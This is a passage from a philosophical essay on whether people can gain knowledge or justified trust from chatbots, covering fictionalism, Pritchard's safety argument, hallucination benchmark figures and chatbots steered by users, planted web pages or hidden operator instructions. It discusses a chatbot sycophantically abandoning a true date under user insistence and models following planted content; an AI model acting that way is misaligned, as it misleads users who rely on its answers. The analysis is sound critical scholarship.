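If the chatbot is right 60% of the time and the reader judges correctly 90% of the time, the probability that a claim the reader believes is true is about 93%. A careful reader could then get mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source. Iizuka doesn't claim that readers are this good, and suspects that a chatbot's human manner makes its errors harder to notice. The calculation also depends on falsehoods being as easy to recognise as truths. If somebody has written the falsehoods to be convincing, and the reader believes 90% of those too, the probability falls to 60%, the same as if the reader had believed everything.

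### Learning from a speaker who isn't there

A chatbot's words may not mean anything. On some theories, words have meaning because a speaker intends to communicate something. Other theories require the speaker to follow conventions that they could have broken, or the words to have the right causal connection to things in the world. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) accepts that on such theories a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, but argues that it is still meaningful within a game of make-believe that we play with it.

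He uses Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is an object whose real features determine what the players should imagine. In a play, a banana can serve as the dagger that kills Caesar, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. In the same way, when a sentence appears on the screen, the user is supposed to imagine that a character has said it.

Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but when she tried it she soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought the program had caused delusional thinking, and people still call this sort of reaction the ELIZA effect. Mallory thinks the secretary was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had believed the program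 was an intelligent being, she would probably have worried about switching it off at night.

People can learn from such a game. A calculator doesn't know any numerals, but we treat the marks on its display as answers, and we learn from them because they correspond reliably to the results of the sums. Similarly, "Siri says the film is on at eight" is literally false on Mallory's view, but someone can still learn from it when to arrive. People can play the same game with a Ouija board, but they learn nothing from it because the letters don't depend on the facts.

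Make-believe therefore explains how people interpret a chatbot, but whether they can gain knowledge from it depends on its reliability. Mallory agrees that these are separate questions, and he doubts that one general theory could cover the reliability of all chatbots. Because the questions are separate, his account is compatible with most views about knowledge, but it can't settle whether Ruth knows the date. It also doesn't apply to every user. Mallory concedes that someone who argues with a Twitter bot, thinking it is a person, isn't playing a game of make-believe. Daniel knows he is talking to a machine, but he doesn't seem to be playing make-believe either.

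Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, also recommends treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, but as a method for philosophers. Scientists learn about one thing by studying another that resembles it in the relevant ways. Bell thinks philosophers can likewise learn about AI systems by studying human testifiers, and that this is more useful than inventing categories such as AI-testimony. For example, they could start from what they already say about choosing between two experts and ask how a layperson should choose between two AI systems that disagree. The method works only if they keep track of how AI systems differ from human testifiers. Bell mentions sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

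### Sincerity, belief and thinner kinds of trust

Pritchard argues that nobody should place interpersonal trust in generative AI. At a minimum, he says, a trustworthy informant must believe the information they present. Liars fail this condition even when what they say happens to be true. A chatbot fails it because, in Pritchard's view, it doesn't understand its output and so can't believe or disbelieve it, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. He thinks that people who trust a chatbot as they would trust a person are making a mistake, which he attributes to the ELIZA effect.

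Pritchard applies the same condition to Stella, the creationist who teaches evolution. He thinks her pupils should rely on her but that she isn't trustworthy, and that they would feel betrayed if they found out what she believed. Even if her commitment to teaching the subject properly is enough for interpersonal trust, as the previous section suggested, that gives little reason to trust chatbots in the same way. A chatbot can output the words "I promise", but there is no obvious way to hold it to the promise. Pritchard's conclusion seems to hold even if his condition is too strict.

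Pritchard's premise that chatbots have no beliefs is more controversial. Functionalists hold that a belief is any state that plays the right role, for instance by responding to evidence and guiding what the system does next. This definition doesn't require a brain. Bell assumes that current AI systems have no mental states, but notes that functionalist theories allow for them and that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are optimistic about existing systems. Pritchard acknowledges some dissent in a footnote. The works he cites against machine understanding and reasoning date from 2019 to 2025, and models have improved a great deal since the earlier ones. Better performance alone wouldn't refute him, though, because he already accepts that a mimic can perform very well.

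Even if the functionalists are right, they still have to show that a chatbot's output expresses what it believes. Mallory points out that a parrot's brain may represent many things without the parrot's "words" expressing any of them.

When the chatbot gave way to Daniel, perhaps it still had an internal state that represented 1890, and would have used that date if he had asked for the bridge's age in a different conversation. In that case its apology didn't express what it believed, which is close to insincerity. Or perhaps the state changed, and the chatbot gave up a true belief just because Daniel insisted. Either way, it might be the kind of thing that can receive interpersonal trust, but it didn't deserve Daniel's.

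None of this prevents people from getting knowledge from chatbots, since people also get knowledge from thermometers. Pritchard's case against knowledge rests on a separate argument that the outputs of generative AI are not safe.

Other philosophers define trust in ways that don't require the trusted party to be a person. C. Thi Nguyen describes one form of trust as an unquestioning attitude. A climber trusts her rope in this sense when she stops wondering whether it will hold. Many people clearly trust chatbots like this. But Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, distinguishes whether someone can feel trust in an object from whether they are justified in relying on it. Nguyen's account addresses the first question but not the second, since a climber can have an unquestioning attitude to a frayed rope.

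Ramón Alvarado thinks AI can deserve at most purely epistemic trust, which is trust in it as a source of knowledge without any assumption of good will, because he sees it as a special kind of instrument. As Freiman summarises the view, AI manipulates its content through epistemic operations and people use it for epistemic tasks. Purely epistemic trust is close to what this reference calls object trust. On this view, users should judge a chatbot by how well it informs them and ignore how friendly it seems.

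Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come with its function, so it doesn't need beliefs or motives. This works well for a system with one clear job, such as finding tumours in scans, but a chatbot's function is less clear. If its function is to give accurate answers, it failed when it agreed with Daniel. But if the company designed it mainly to keep customers happy, agreeing with him may have fulfilled its function. It would then be trustworthy by the company's standard, even though it was useless to someone who wanted to know the date.

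### When nobody can vouch for the instrument

Koskinen argues that no existing account of trust fits science that depends on AI. She starts from what she calls the "necessary trust view", which combines Hardwig's conclusion that scientists have to trust their colleagues with the claim that scientists can trust only people who can answer for their actions. Ordinary instruments fit this view, because a biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust the people who built it, who do.

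Koskinen thinks AI breaks this chain. She borrows the idea of essential opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is essentially opaque to someone whose nature prevents them from knowing everything about it that matters for knowledge. Many AI systems are opaque in this way even to their developers, so nobody can fully vouch for them.

One of Koskinen's examples is a printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to attack image classifiers, systems that label what is in a picture. To a person, the patch looks like a small, round jumble of psychedelic colours. When it was in the picture, classifiers labelled the picture as a toaster, whatever else was there. Developers can allow for this weakness now that they know about it, but it is still not entirely clear why the patch works. She observes that a scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a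 toaster, but might easily miss a less ridiculous mistake.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offer a reliabilist answer. They say that scientists are justified in using an opaque process if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. Scientists can show this by testing the process, checking whether its results hold up under varied conditions, examining its record of successes and failures, and drawing on expert knowledge. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but objects that it replaces trust with reliance and leaves out responsibility.

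Another suggestion is to treat the scientist and the AI system as one extended agent, with the scientist answering for both. But it is hard to see how she could answer for a process she can't follow. Human minds are opaque too, and scientists often can't say how a good idea came to them. Koskinen replies that their colleagues ask for reasons that others can examine, rather than accepting a claim because of what went on in somebody's head, and an AI system's result may come without such reasons. Koskinen sees no such problem when a system only suggests a hypothesis and scientists then justify it by other means.

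Her conclusion depends on the necessary trust view. A reliabilist can reject that view and say that well-tested instruments are enough. The demand for somebody who understands everything relevant may also be too strict. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, yet its makers could still answer for its purity and how well it had been tested. But every aspirin tablet is much like the ones in the trials, whereas a chatbot that reads new web pages every day may be working with text that didn't exist when the company tested it.

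### Is a steered chatbot faulty or insincere?

On the instrument view, steering is a problem because it makes the output unstable. Users can sometimes correct for this. If Daniel knew that the chatbot changes its answers under pressure, he could ask his question without mentioning 1882 and ignore any answer it gave after he started arguing, much as he would correct for a clock that runs fast. Leila can't do this, because she doesn't know which pages the chatbot read or who wrote them. A hidden instruction from the operator is just as hard to correct for.

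A misleading instrument isn't always faulty, however. If a greengrocer rigs his scales to add 50 grams, they work exactly as he intends, and the customer's complaint is against him. Goldberg's account deals well with this sort of case because it is based on what people were entitled to expect from those responsible for the instrument. It is less helpful when the person steering a chatbot's answers is a stranger with a website who didn't build the chatbot and is unknown to its users.

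Wheeler's view most easily allows a chatbot to be an insincere speaker. A chatbot that keeps quiet about a product's faults because of a hidden instruction meets his test for a testifier, and its silence is to the customer's disadvantage. But if Leila's chatbot had repeated 1882 from the invented local history, it would have been more like an honest person passing on someone else's lie. Pritchard would say that the chatbot is neither honest nor dishonest. He also points out that a liar would probably stick to the story when challenged, whereas a chatbot usually backs down at once.

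Pritchard's view seems closest to the truth about the chatbot itself, unless the functionalists can show that the chatbot has beliefs and that its answers present them. A dishonest person may still be involved, such as whoever invented the local history. But Daniel ended up with a false belief even though nobody in his case was dishonest. He sincerely believed the date was 1882, and the company may never have wanted the chatbot to give in to him.

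Evidence of steering can be a defeater for both a speaker's word and an instrument's reading, so users can respond to it without first settling whether an AI system is a testifier, an instrument or neither.

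## The argument that generative AI is too easily wrong to give knowledge

Ruth can learn the Forth Bridge's opening date from a chatbot, as she might learn the temperature from a thermometer, only if the chatbot is a good instrument. Pritchard argues that generative AI, the kind that produces text or pictures, is not good enough for anyone to know something just by trusting it. He accepts that its answers are very likely to be accurate, but objects that even when an answer is right, it could easily have been wrong.

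### The parachute and the lottery ticket

Pritchard's argument has five steps:

1. It is appropriate to rely on something only if the outcome you rely on it for is safe, meaning that it could not easily fail to happen. All trust involves reliance, so an unsafe source is untrustworthy.
2. Knowledge also requires safety, in that the belief, formed as it was, could not easily have been false.
3. A source can be reliable and still be unsafe.
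4. Generative AI is a source of this kind.
5. So believing something merely because it came from generative AI is not a route to knowledge.

Someone dangling from a penthouse balcony may never fall, but his survival is unsafe because losing his grip would be enough to make him fall. If he were watching television in the lounge, his survival would be safe. Pritchard then imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever anyone pulls the cord. He calls this parachute reliable but says that nobody should trust it. In his view, skydivers carry a second parachute so that they could not easily end up without one that opens.

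Pritchard's example for knowledge is a ticket in a national lottery. If the long odds are your only reason for believing your ticket lost, you are almost certainly right. But he says you don't know it lost, because you would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. You can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the right numbers. He adds that you would be appalled if somebody tore up your ticket just because the odds were against it.

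The fourth step depends on hallucinations, which are false, unsupported statements that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. Pritchard thinks that models give true answers by default, because their training makes them imitate well-informed people, but that nothing in the process requires the answers to be true. He borrows Johan Fredrikzon's phrase "epistemic indifference" for this. Such a source will mostly be right, but it will also produce falsehoods easily and in surprising places.

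He takes an example from image recognition. A system may describe one picture accurately and get another badly wrong, although a person can't see any difference between them. This is good evidence of fragility, because a tiny change is enough to cause an error. But the study he cites dates from 2019, and its researchers deliberately searched for changes that would fool the system. Changes that take a search to find could not easily happen by accident.

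Pritchard limits his conclusion to current generative AI and to people who believe something solely because the AI produced it. The conclusion would not apply if developers made their systems safe. Someone who expects hallucinations and checks for them can also gain knowledge with a chatbot's help, because her belief then has independent support.

How much support she needs is unclear. If Ruth finds the date in a railway history, she clearly has enough, though her belief then rests mostly on the book. If she only remembers that the bridge is Victorian, she would reject an answer of 1980 but not 1882. Her memory would let her catch large errors but not small ones, so it could support her belief that the bridge is over a century old better than her belief about the year.

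### Safety or good odds?

The parachute example doesn't show that reliance requires safety. One failure in a hundred jumps is a terrible record, whatever the cause, and most people would refuse a parachute with that record. A second parachute also improves the odds. If each fails independently once in a hundred jumps, both will fail on the same jump once in ten thousand. So a skydiver who cared only about the probability of dying would make the same choices as one who cared about safety.

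When less is at stake, people sensibly rely on things that could easily be wrong. A gardener who hears that there is a 90% chance of rain can skip watering, though the rain might easily miss her garden. The torn ticket example also seems to depend on stakes. Checking takes almost no effort and the ticket might be worth millions, so tearing it up unchecked is foolish however unlikely it is to win. The same person could reasonably assume the ticket will lose when deciding whether to buy a yacht.

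Fragility matters to someone deciding what to rely on, because something fragile may fail in new conditions. If a parachute only just opens on dry days, its record on those days is a poor guide to whether it will open in the rain. Similarly, a chatbot's excellent test results are less reassuring if slightly different wording would have produced different answers. But this is a reason to ask how reliable something will be in the conditions where you will use it, not to demand safety as well as reliability.

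The lottery makes a better case for the second step. The odds against a single ticket can be tens of millions to one, and newspapers probably misprint results more often than that. If knowledge depended only on the probability of error, the odds would be a better way to know that a ticket lost than the newspaper, and hardly anyone thinks they are. Safety explains why, since several checks would have to fail for the newspaper to print the wrong numbers, but a slightly different bounce of a ball could change the winner.

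Not everyone accepts the explanation. Pritchard cites an exchange with Stephen Hetherington, who argues that knowledge can include luck, and a paper by S. O. Palermos on whether reliability, properly understood, could imply safety. Still, the lottery is a problem for anyone who thinks a high success rate is enough for knowledge. It supports Pritchard's claim about knowledge more strongly than his claim about trustworthiness. A chatbot might be fine to rely on when choosing a film or settling a friendly argument, even if nobody can know things just by trusting it.

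### Asking a chatbot, or asking this one about a famous bridge

By the time Ruth asked, the year the Forth Bridge opened could not easily have been different. So her belief is unsafe only if her method could easily have given her a different, false belief. Whether that is so depends on how we describe the method.

If the method is "asking a chatbot", it includes asking weak models about minor poets and asking for references that turn out to be invented. That method could easily produce a false belief, so Ruth's belief looks unsafe. If the method is "asking this model for a well-documented date, without arguing", it may produce hardly any false beliefs in similar cases. But we can't describe the method as narrowly as we like, because "asking this model a question that it happens to answer correctly" never leads to a false belief and would make every lucky guess safe.

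A sensible description groups cases that the same process handles in much the same way. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) explains why famous and obscure facts should be grouped separately. Tests that stick to well-known facts can hide how badly models do on rare ones, such as which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. Although that question looks much like one about when the Forth Bridge opened, the bridge's opening date appears in many of a model's training documents and the television station in few or none.

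Pritchard's own examples also depend on describing the method fairly narrowly. He says that you can learn the lottery result from a *respected* newspaper, which would be unsafe if he treated everything in print, including supermarket tabloids, as one source. If the reader's choice of newspaper is part of her method, Ruth's choice of model and question ought to be part of hers.

Pritchard could reply that someone who chooses carefully is no longer merely trusting the AI, since she has independent reason to think it will be right about this sort of thing. That would protect his conclusion but make it apply to very few people, because almost everybody has some idea that chatbots are more reliable about capital cities than about a neighbour's birthday. The argument would then count only against people who believe whatever any chatbot produces, and people that uncritical would have the same problem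 with newspapers.

A model's choice of words is partly random, so even a model as good on bridges as any could be may have a one-in-a-million chance of producing "1882". If that makes its answer like the lottery ticket, where a small random difference would have changed the result, then no chatbot that works this way could ever give knowledge by itself, however accurate it became. But an operator can turn the randomness down almost to nothing, and it would be odd if Ruth's knowledge depended on that setting when the answer would have been the same practically every time. It seems more reasonable to treat such a small chance as remote, although a defender of safety then has to explain why the winning ticket, which is even less likely, is not remote too.

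### Would human speakers pass?

If the safety requirement is strict enough to exclude every chatbot, it probably excludes many people as well. A stranger who correctly tells a traveller to take the second left to her hotel might easily have said the third. Friends misremember dates, and doctors at the end of a long shift confuse drugs with similar names. Most people would still say that we learn from such speakers when they get it right.

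Pritchard says that experts' errors differ in kind from a model's hallucinations. A mistaken expert was trying to be accurate, and a lying expert says something he believes is false, while a hallucinating model does neither. This may be true, but safety depends on how easily a belief could have been false, not on whether the speaker was trying to be accurate. For example, an exhausted doctor who is doing her best may be a less safe source than a well-rested doctor who is bored.

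Indifference to truth doesn't make a source unsafe either. A thermometer is indifferent to truth, but a good one gives safe readings because the temperature controls the mercury. Stella's pupils also form safe beliefs, whatever she believes about evolution, as long as she sticks to the textbook. Safety depends on whether something keeps the output in line with the facts. In a chatbot, that might be its training on thousands of documents that agree, or a search that finds a good page.

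The same gap appears in the debate about whether chatbots produce "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that shows no concern for truth. Slater applies the term to chatbots in *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*, as he and his co-authors had done before. *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), an opinion piece in the college newspaper The Bachelor, concludes that all of a model's output is bullshit in this sense, even if most of it is true. That is a fair reading of Frankfurt, but it means that Ruth can't use the label to decide whether to believe a particular answer. Wyatt's *Output first* instead proposes an account of bullshit based on the quality of a model's output, which is closer to what a reader needs.

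A better way to separate experts from chatbots is by whether they know where their knowledge stops and say so. Good experts often do. If Ruth asks a railway historian about a bridge he has never studied, he will probably tell her to look it up, in which case his ignorance doesn't mislead her. An uncle who has an answer for everything is often right too, but his family learns not to rely on him. We should ask whether a chatbot behaves more like the historian or the uncle.

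### Taking it back

Pritchard's main evidence for indifference is that a model usually withdraws a hallucinated claim as soon as a user points out that it is false. He concludes that the word "hallucination" is misleading, because it suggests that the model was convinced of what it said. In his view, the model had a defective idea of a good answer, in which accuracy is one consideration among others.

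But careful people withdraw a false statement when someone points out the error. If I tell you that the shop shuts at six and you remind me that it is Sunday, I will take it back immediately, and nobody would accuse me of not caring about the truth. Someone indifferent to the truth would give up true statements as readily as false ones. Daniel's chatbot did give up a true one, and experiments are needed to find out how often models do this.

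Even if a model always gave way when challenged, that would not show that its first answers were unrelated to the truth. A shy pupil may know the right date and abandon it when a teacher insists on another. Her retraction is not evidence about the date, but her first answer was still good. A model's first answer may also depend mostly on the text it learned from, and its retraction on later training that rewarded agreement. Ruth never argued with the chatbot, so its behaviour under pressure bears on her belief only indirectly.

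### Knowing when not to answer

Yona and colleagues doubt that models can reliably tell which of their answers are wrong. They distinguish calibration from discrimination, which people often confuse. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its success rate, so that answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. It *discriminates* if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that is 60% confident in every answer, and right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to believe.

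Discrimination is usually measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the studies that Yona and colleagues review, models mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, though some of those models, such as GPT-4, are now old. Yona and colleagues also simulated a well-calibrated model that scores 0.71 and gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining doubtful questions, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With a score of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

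More recent evidence comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. It tests how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets them decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so the rate shows how often a model guessed when it could not answer correctly. In October and November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

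The last figure means that when GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and declined the rest. It doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers are false. Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly. But it was wrong on only 20% of all the questions, and on 25% of those it tried to answer.

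The firm also publishes a net score, which rises with right answers, falls with wrong ones and is unaffected by refusals. It was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. If we take the score as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones and combine it with the hallucination rate, Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, someone who believed every answer would have been misled by about one in 14 of Carbon's and one in five of Opus's.

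This is a much gentler trade-off than the one in the simulation, though it compares two different models. Carbon gave six or seven fewer right answers per hundred questions than Opus, and about 13 fewer wrong ones. But caution does mean fewer right answers. On the previous version of the test, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*, Argon guessed far less than GPT-6 Astra but answered only 51% of the questions correctly, against 63%. A model can even have a low rate when it answers almost nothing correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest rate on that earlier version, 1%.

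Ruth can't tell from these figures how likely a chatbot is to be wrong about the Forth Bridge. Yona and colleagues count the original AA-Omniscience among tests of obscure facts, and the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Results differ for ordinary requests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* describes a test that OpenAI ran on anonymised ChatGPT requests in 2025, with web search switched on. About 6.2% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses contained at least one error, although other AI models checked the responses and could have missed some errors. Companies can also define hallucination as they like. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later 2%, while Artificial Analysis measured 51%.

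Pritchard cares about whether a belief could easily have been wrong, and a model's rate of guessing is still closer to that than its accuracy is. Two fuel gauges might break equally often, but one goes blank when it breaks and the other points to half. If the second gauge is working and reads half, a driver who trusts it will be right, but she could easily have been wrong, because it would also have read half if it had broken. The first gauge protects her from this because it gives no reading when it breaks. A model that declines to answer when it lacks the answer protects its readers similarly, even if it lacks the answer quite often.

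Yona and colleagues suggest that, besides answering or declining, a model could express how sure it is. They want its wording to match its internal uncertainty, so that "I am confident" would mean that it would probably give the same answer if asked again. This is close to one part of safety, because if an answer is true and the model would have given it again, Ruth was not just lucky with the random choices behind it. But matching wording to uncertainty doesn't protect against a stable mistake, which the model would repeat with the same confidence. They also say that current models are poor at expressing their uncertainty faithfully.

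### One verdict for every model

In his fourth step, Pritchard infers that generative AI as a kind of technology is unsafe because of the way it works. All four of these models are generative AI, but one guessed on 4% of the questions it couldn't answer and another on 59%, so what they have in common doesn't determine how readily they make things up. The same company's models can differ even more from one year to the next. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives a rate of 88% for Google's best model of November 2025, though the test has changed since, so the comparison with Gemini 4 is only rough.

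He could answer that 4% is not zero, and that a low error rate was never supposed to prove safety, since even the parachute opened 99% of the time. This is consistent, but he would still need evidence that the better models are fragile, and his main evidence is that models hallucinate. If frequent hallucinations show that a model could easily be wrong, rare ones must be at least weak evidence that it could not. A direct test would be to ask the same question many times in slightly different words and check whether the answer stays correct. The result would apply only to a particular model and type of question, and it might well be good for famous bridges and bad for minor television series.

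The spread also creates a problem for readers who don't know which model they are using. Suppose Ruth opens whichever app is nearest, and it happens to run on a cautious model when most others would have guessed. She resembles Henry, who looked at the one real barn in a county full of façades. If she uses the cautious model because she knows its record, she is more like someone who buys a respected newspaper from a rack of bad ones, and few people would say that the bad ones stop her from knowing what she reads. This difference could decide whether she knows an obscure fact, but it probably doesn't matter for the opening date of the Forth Bridge, since any leading model would very likely have given her 1890.

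These figures describe errors that models make when nobody is trying to cause them. Manipulation is a separate reason for distrust, because even a model that never guessed could repeat a falsehood that somebody had planted for it to find.

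## The argument that a source anyone can steer cannot be trusted

Daniel got a chatbot to change its answer about the Forth Bridge by protesting twice, although nothing about the bridge had changed. If any user can do that, perhaps nobody should believe what a chatbot tells them. The argument might run as follows:

1. To know something from a source's word, a person must be entitled to trust the source.
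2. Nobody is entitled to trust a source unless its answers depend on the facts.
3. Any user can change a chatbot's answers without changing the facts.
4. So nobody is entitled to trust a chatbot, and nobody can know anything from its word.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, because the closest sources each supply only part of it. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), argues that no single number can express how reliable a chatbot is, partly because its output depends on how the user phrases the question. Romain Brette comes near the third premise in a blog post, *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, where he points out that a model trained on claims both that the Earth is round and that it is flat will answer differently depending on how the user cues it. Miller and Record, in *Justified Belief in a Digital Age* (2013), argued before chatbots were common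 that people are less justified in believing a search engine's results if they can't see how it chose them. Neither Magnus nor Miller and Record conclude that such sources can never give knowledge.

The first premise is plausible only if "trust" means reliance. Evelyn, who overheard that the ice cream shop was open, could learn this without trusting anyone in the interpersonal sense, but she had to be entitled to rely on what she heard.

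Internalists and externalists will read the second premise differently. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist standards for knowledge but fail internalist ones. It defends the internalist standard, arguing that passing on knowledge relies on it. An internalist would probably also want Ruth to have some reason to think the chatbot's answers depend on the facts. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, side with the reliabilists, holding that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, so long as it reliably tracks it. On either reading, the argument works only if answers a user can change don't depend on the facts, and that assumption is its weakest point.

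### A thermometer in a warm hand

Anyone can make a room thermometer read 30 degrees by holding the bulb in their hand. People can still learn the temperature of a room from a thermometer, because the reading depends on the air when nobody is touching the bulb. A chatbot's answers could likewise depend on the facts when nobody is steering them. To rule this out, the argument needs a much stronger premise, such as that somebody is nearly always steering them.

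A source that users couldn't change at all would not be better, because they couldn't correct its errors. If Ruth's chatbot had started with the wrong year and she had typed in a passage from a good railway history, it ought to have changed its answer. That would not count as steering, because she would have given it new evidence. Daniel gave it only his insistence, which is some evidence, though weak, since people who insist on a date sometimes know it. The chatbot might reasonably have become a little less sure, but it was wrong to give up its answer completely.

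Other kinds of pressure contain no evidence. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) found that a model's position can shift when the user stops disputing the facts and demands to be trusted instead.

Sometimes an answer changes because the question has changed, even though the words are the same. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, give the example of a user who mentions living in Ohio and then asks about "state senators", and who should hear about Ohio's. If someone asks whether it is acceptable to eat with the left hand, the right answer in India differs from the right answer in most other countries. Changes like these make a chatbot more useful. The argument should worry us only when the question and the evidence stay the same and a true answer becomes a false one.

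### Whose answer can each party change?

The third premise is about what any user can do, which is change the answers in their own conversation. Daniel's protests did not change what Ruth read. Anyone can write nonsense in the margins of their own encyclopedia, but that gives the owners of other copies no reason to doubt theirs. The premise is true, but it doesn't show that a stranger has steered the answer in front of you.

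A user who steers her own conversation can at least see what she typed, though she may not notice that it was leading. If she asks why the Forth Bridge took until 1882 to finish, she has suggested a date without meaning to. In *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, Germani and Spitale (2026) warn that asking a model to "confirm" or "demonstrate" a conclusion creates the appearance of evidence. One example is a request for an "objective analysis" demonstrating why stricter migration controls improve social cohesion. Someone could type that and sincerely believe they had asked for an analysis. Leading wording is even harder to notice when the system saves notes about a user, because something she said months ago can affect today's answer. Marchal and colleagues expect future systems to remember people's preferences and past conversations for much longer.

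People also share chatbots' answers. Suppose Daniel posts a screenshot showing only the chatbot's last message, in which it agrees that the bridge opened in 1882. His friends can't see that he argued for the date, so they are much less able than he is to judge the answer. Germani and Spitale say that a user who shapes an answer to fit what they already believe, and then presents it as objective analysis, is deceiving people, even if unknowingly. Anyone reading someone else's chat should therefore want to see the whole conversation.

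Outsiders are a more serious threat, because they can change the answers that other people get. But this takes more than the third premise describes. A stranger has to publish a page, the search has to retrieve it, and the model has to follow it over any accurate pages it finds. People have done this successfully, but how likely it is must depend on the subject. Hardly anyone gains from a false opening date for a bridge, while a hotel owner has an obvious reason to influence what chatbots tell tourists about the hotel.

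A chatbot's developer or operator can change everybody's answers at once, and the conversation may show no sign of it. Asking again in a new conversation doesn't help, because the same hidden instruction will be there too. However, few people have this power, and it is much like a newspaper owner's power over reporters. Most readers think they can learn the football scores from a newspaper even if they wouldn't believe its articles about the owner's other businesses. It seems reasonable to treat a chatbot the same way and be most careful about subjects in which the company has an interest.

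Calling any of these parties "steerable" can mean that someone could steer it, that steering is likely, or that there is evidence it has been steered. Anyone might bribe a witness, but that possibility alone is no reason to doubt the witness you are listening to. If a third of the witnesses in a certain kind of trial take bribes, you should be cautious about all of them, even without evidence about this one. If you hear that somebody paid this witness, you have a defeater for his testimony in particular. The argument starts from the possibility of steering, but its conclusion requires either a high likelihood or actual evidence of it.

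The argument fails even if likelihood is the wrong measure, as Pritchard might object. He thinks that knowledge requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false, but most ways of steering an answer never come close to happening. Suppose Ruth had half remembered 1882 and nearly typed "It was 1882, wasn't it?" before deciding to ask a plain question. Her belief that it was 1890 would then look unsafe, because she came close to getting a false answer. If she always asks plain questions, it looks much safer. So whether a user knows something from a chatbot can depend partly on her own habits, which is not true of someone reading a printed encyclopedia.

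### What steering does to the odds

A likelihood ratio measures how much an answer should change our minds. It is the probability that the source would give the answer if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would give the same answer if the claim were false. Bayes' theorem says that

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If nobody has pressed the model, it asserts the claim 95% of the time when the claim is true and 5% of the time when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19, so when the model asserts the claim, her odds become 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95.

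The table shows how that probability changes when somebody steers the model. The figures are illustrative and do not come from tests of any real model.

| Situation | Asserts the claim if true | Asserts it if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steers | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.95 |
| The user leads the model towards the claim | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.62 |
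| 1% chance of planted content | 95% | 5.9% | 16 | 0.94 |
| 30% chance of planted content | 93.5% | 30.5% | 3.1 | 0.75 |
| Planted content certainly present | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.50 |

When a user leads the model, its agreement is very weak evidence that she is right, because it would probably have agreed even if she were wrong. For much the same reason, English and American courts generally stop lawyers from asking their own witnesses leading questions. The 60% in the table is a guess, and real rates vary with the model and the task. *BrokenMath* (2025), for example, found that GPT-5 produced proofs of false mathematical statements in 29% of cases.

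If the model doesn't go along with her, though, she learns a lot. On the same figures, it fails to assert the claim 2% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false. Its failure to assert the claim therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 20, and if she started from even odds, she should now be about 95% sure that it is false. This is as informative as an answer from a model that nobody pressed. So someone who argues with a chatbot learns more if it doesn't come to agree with them than if it does.

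The claim's initial plausibility also matters. If the reader thought it had only a 10% chance of being true, an unprompted assertion raises that to 68%. If she led the model to the assertion, the chance rises only to 15%. Someone who gets a chatbot to agree with their eccentric theory should remain almost as doubtful of it as before.

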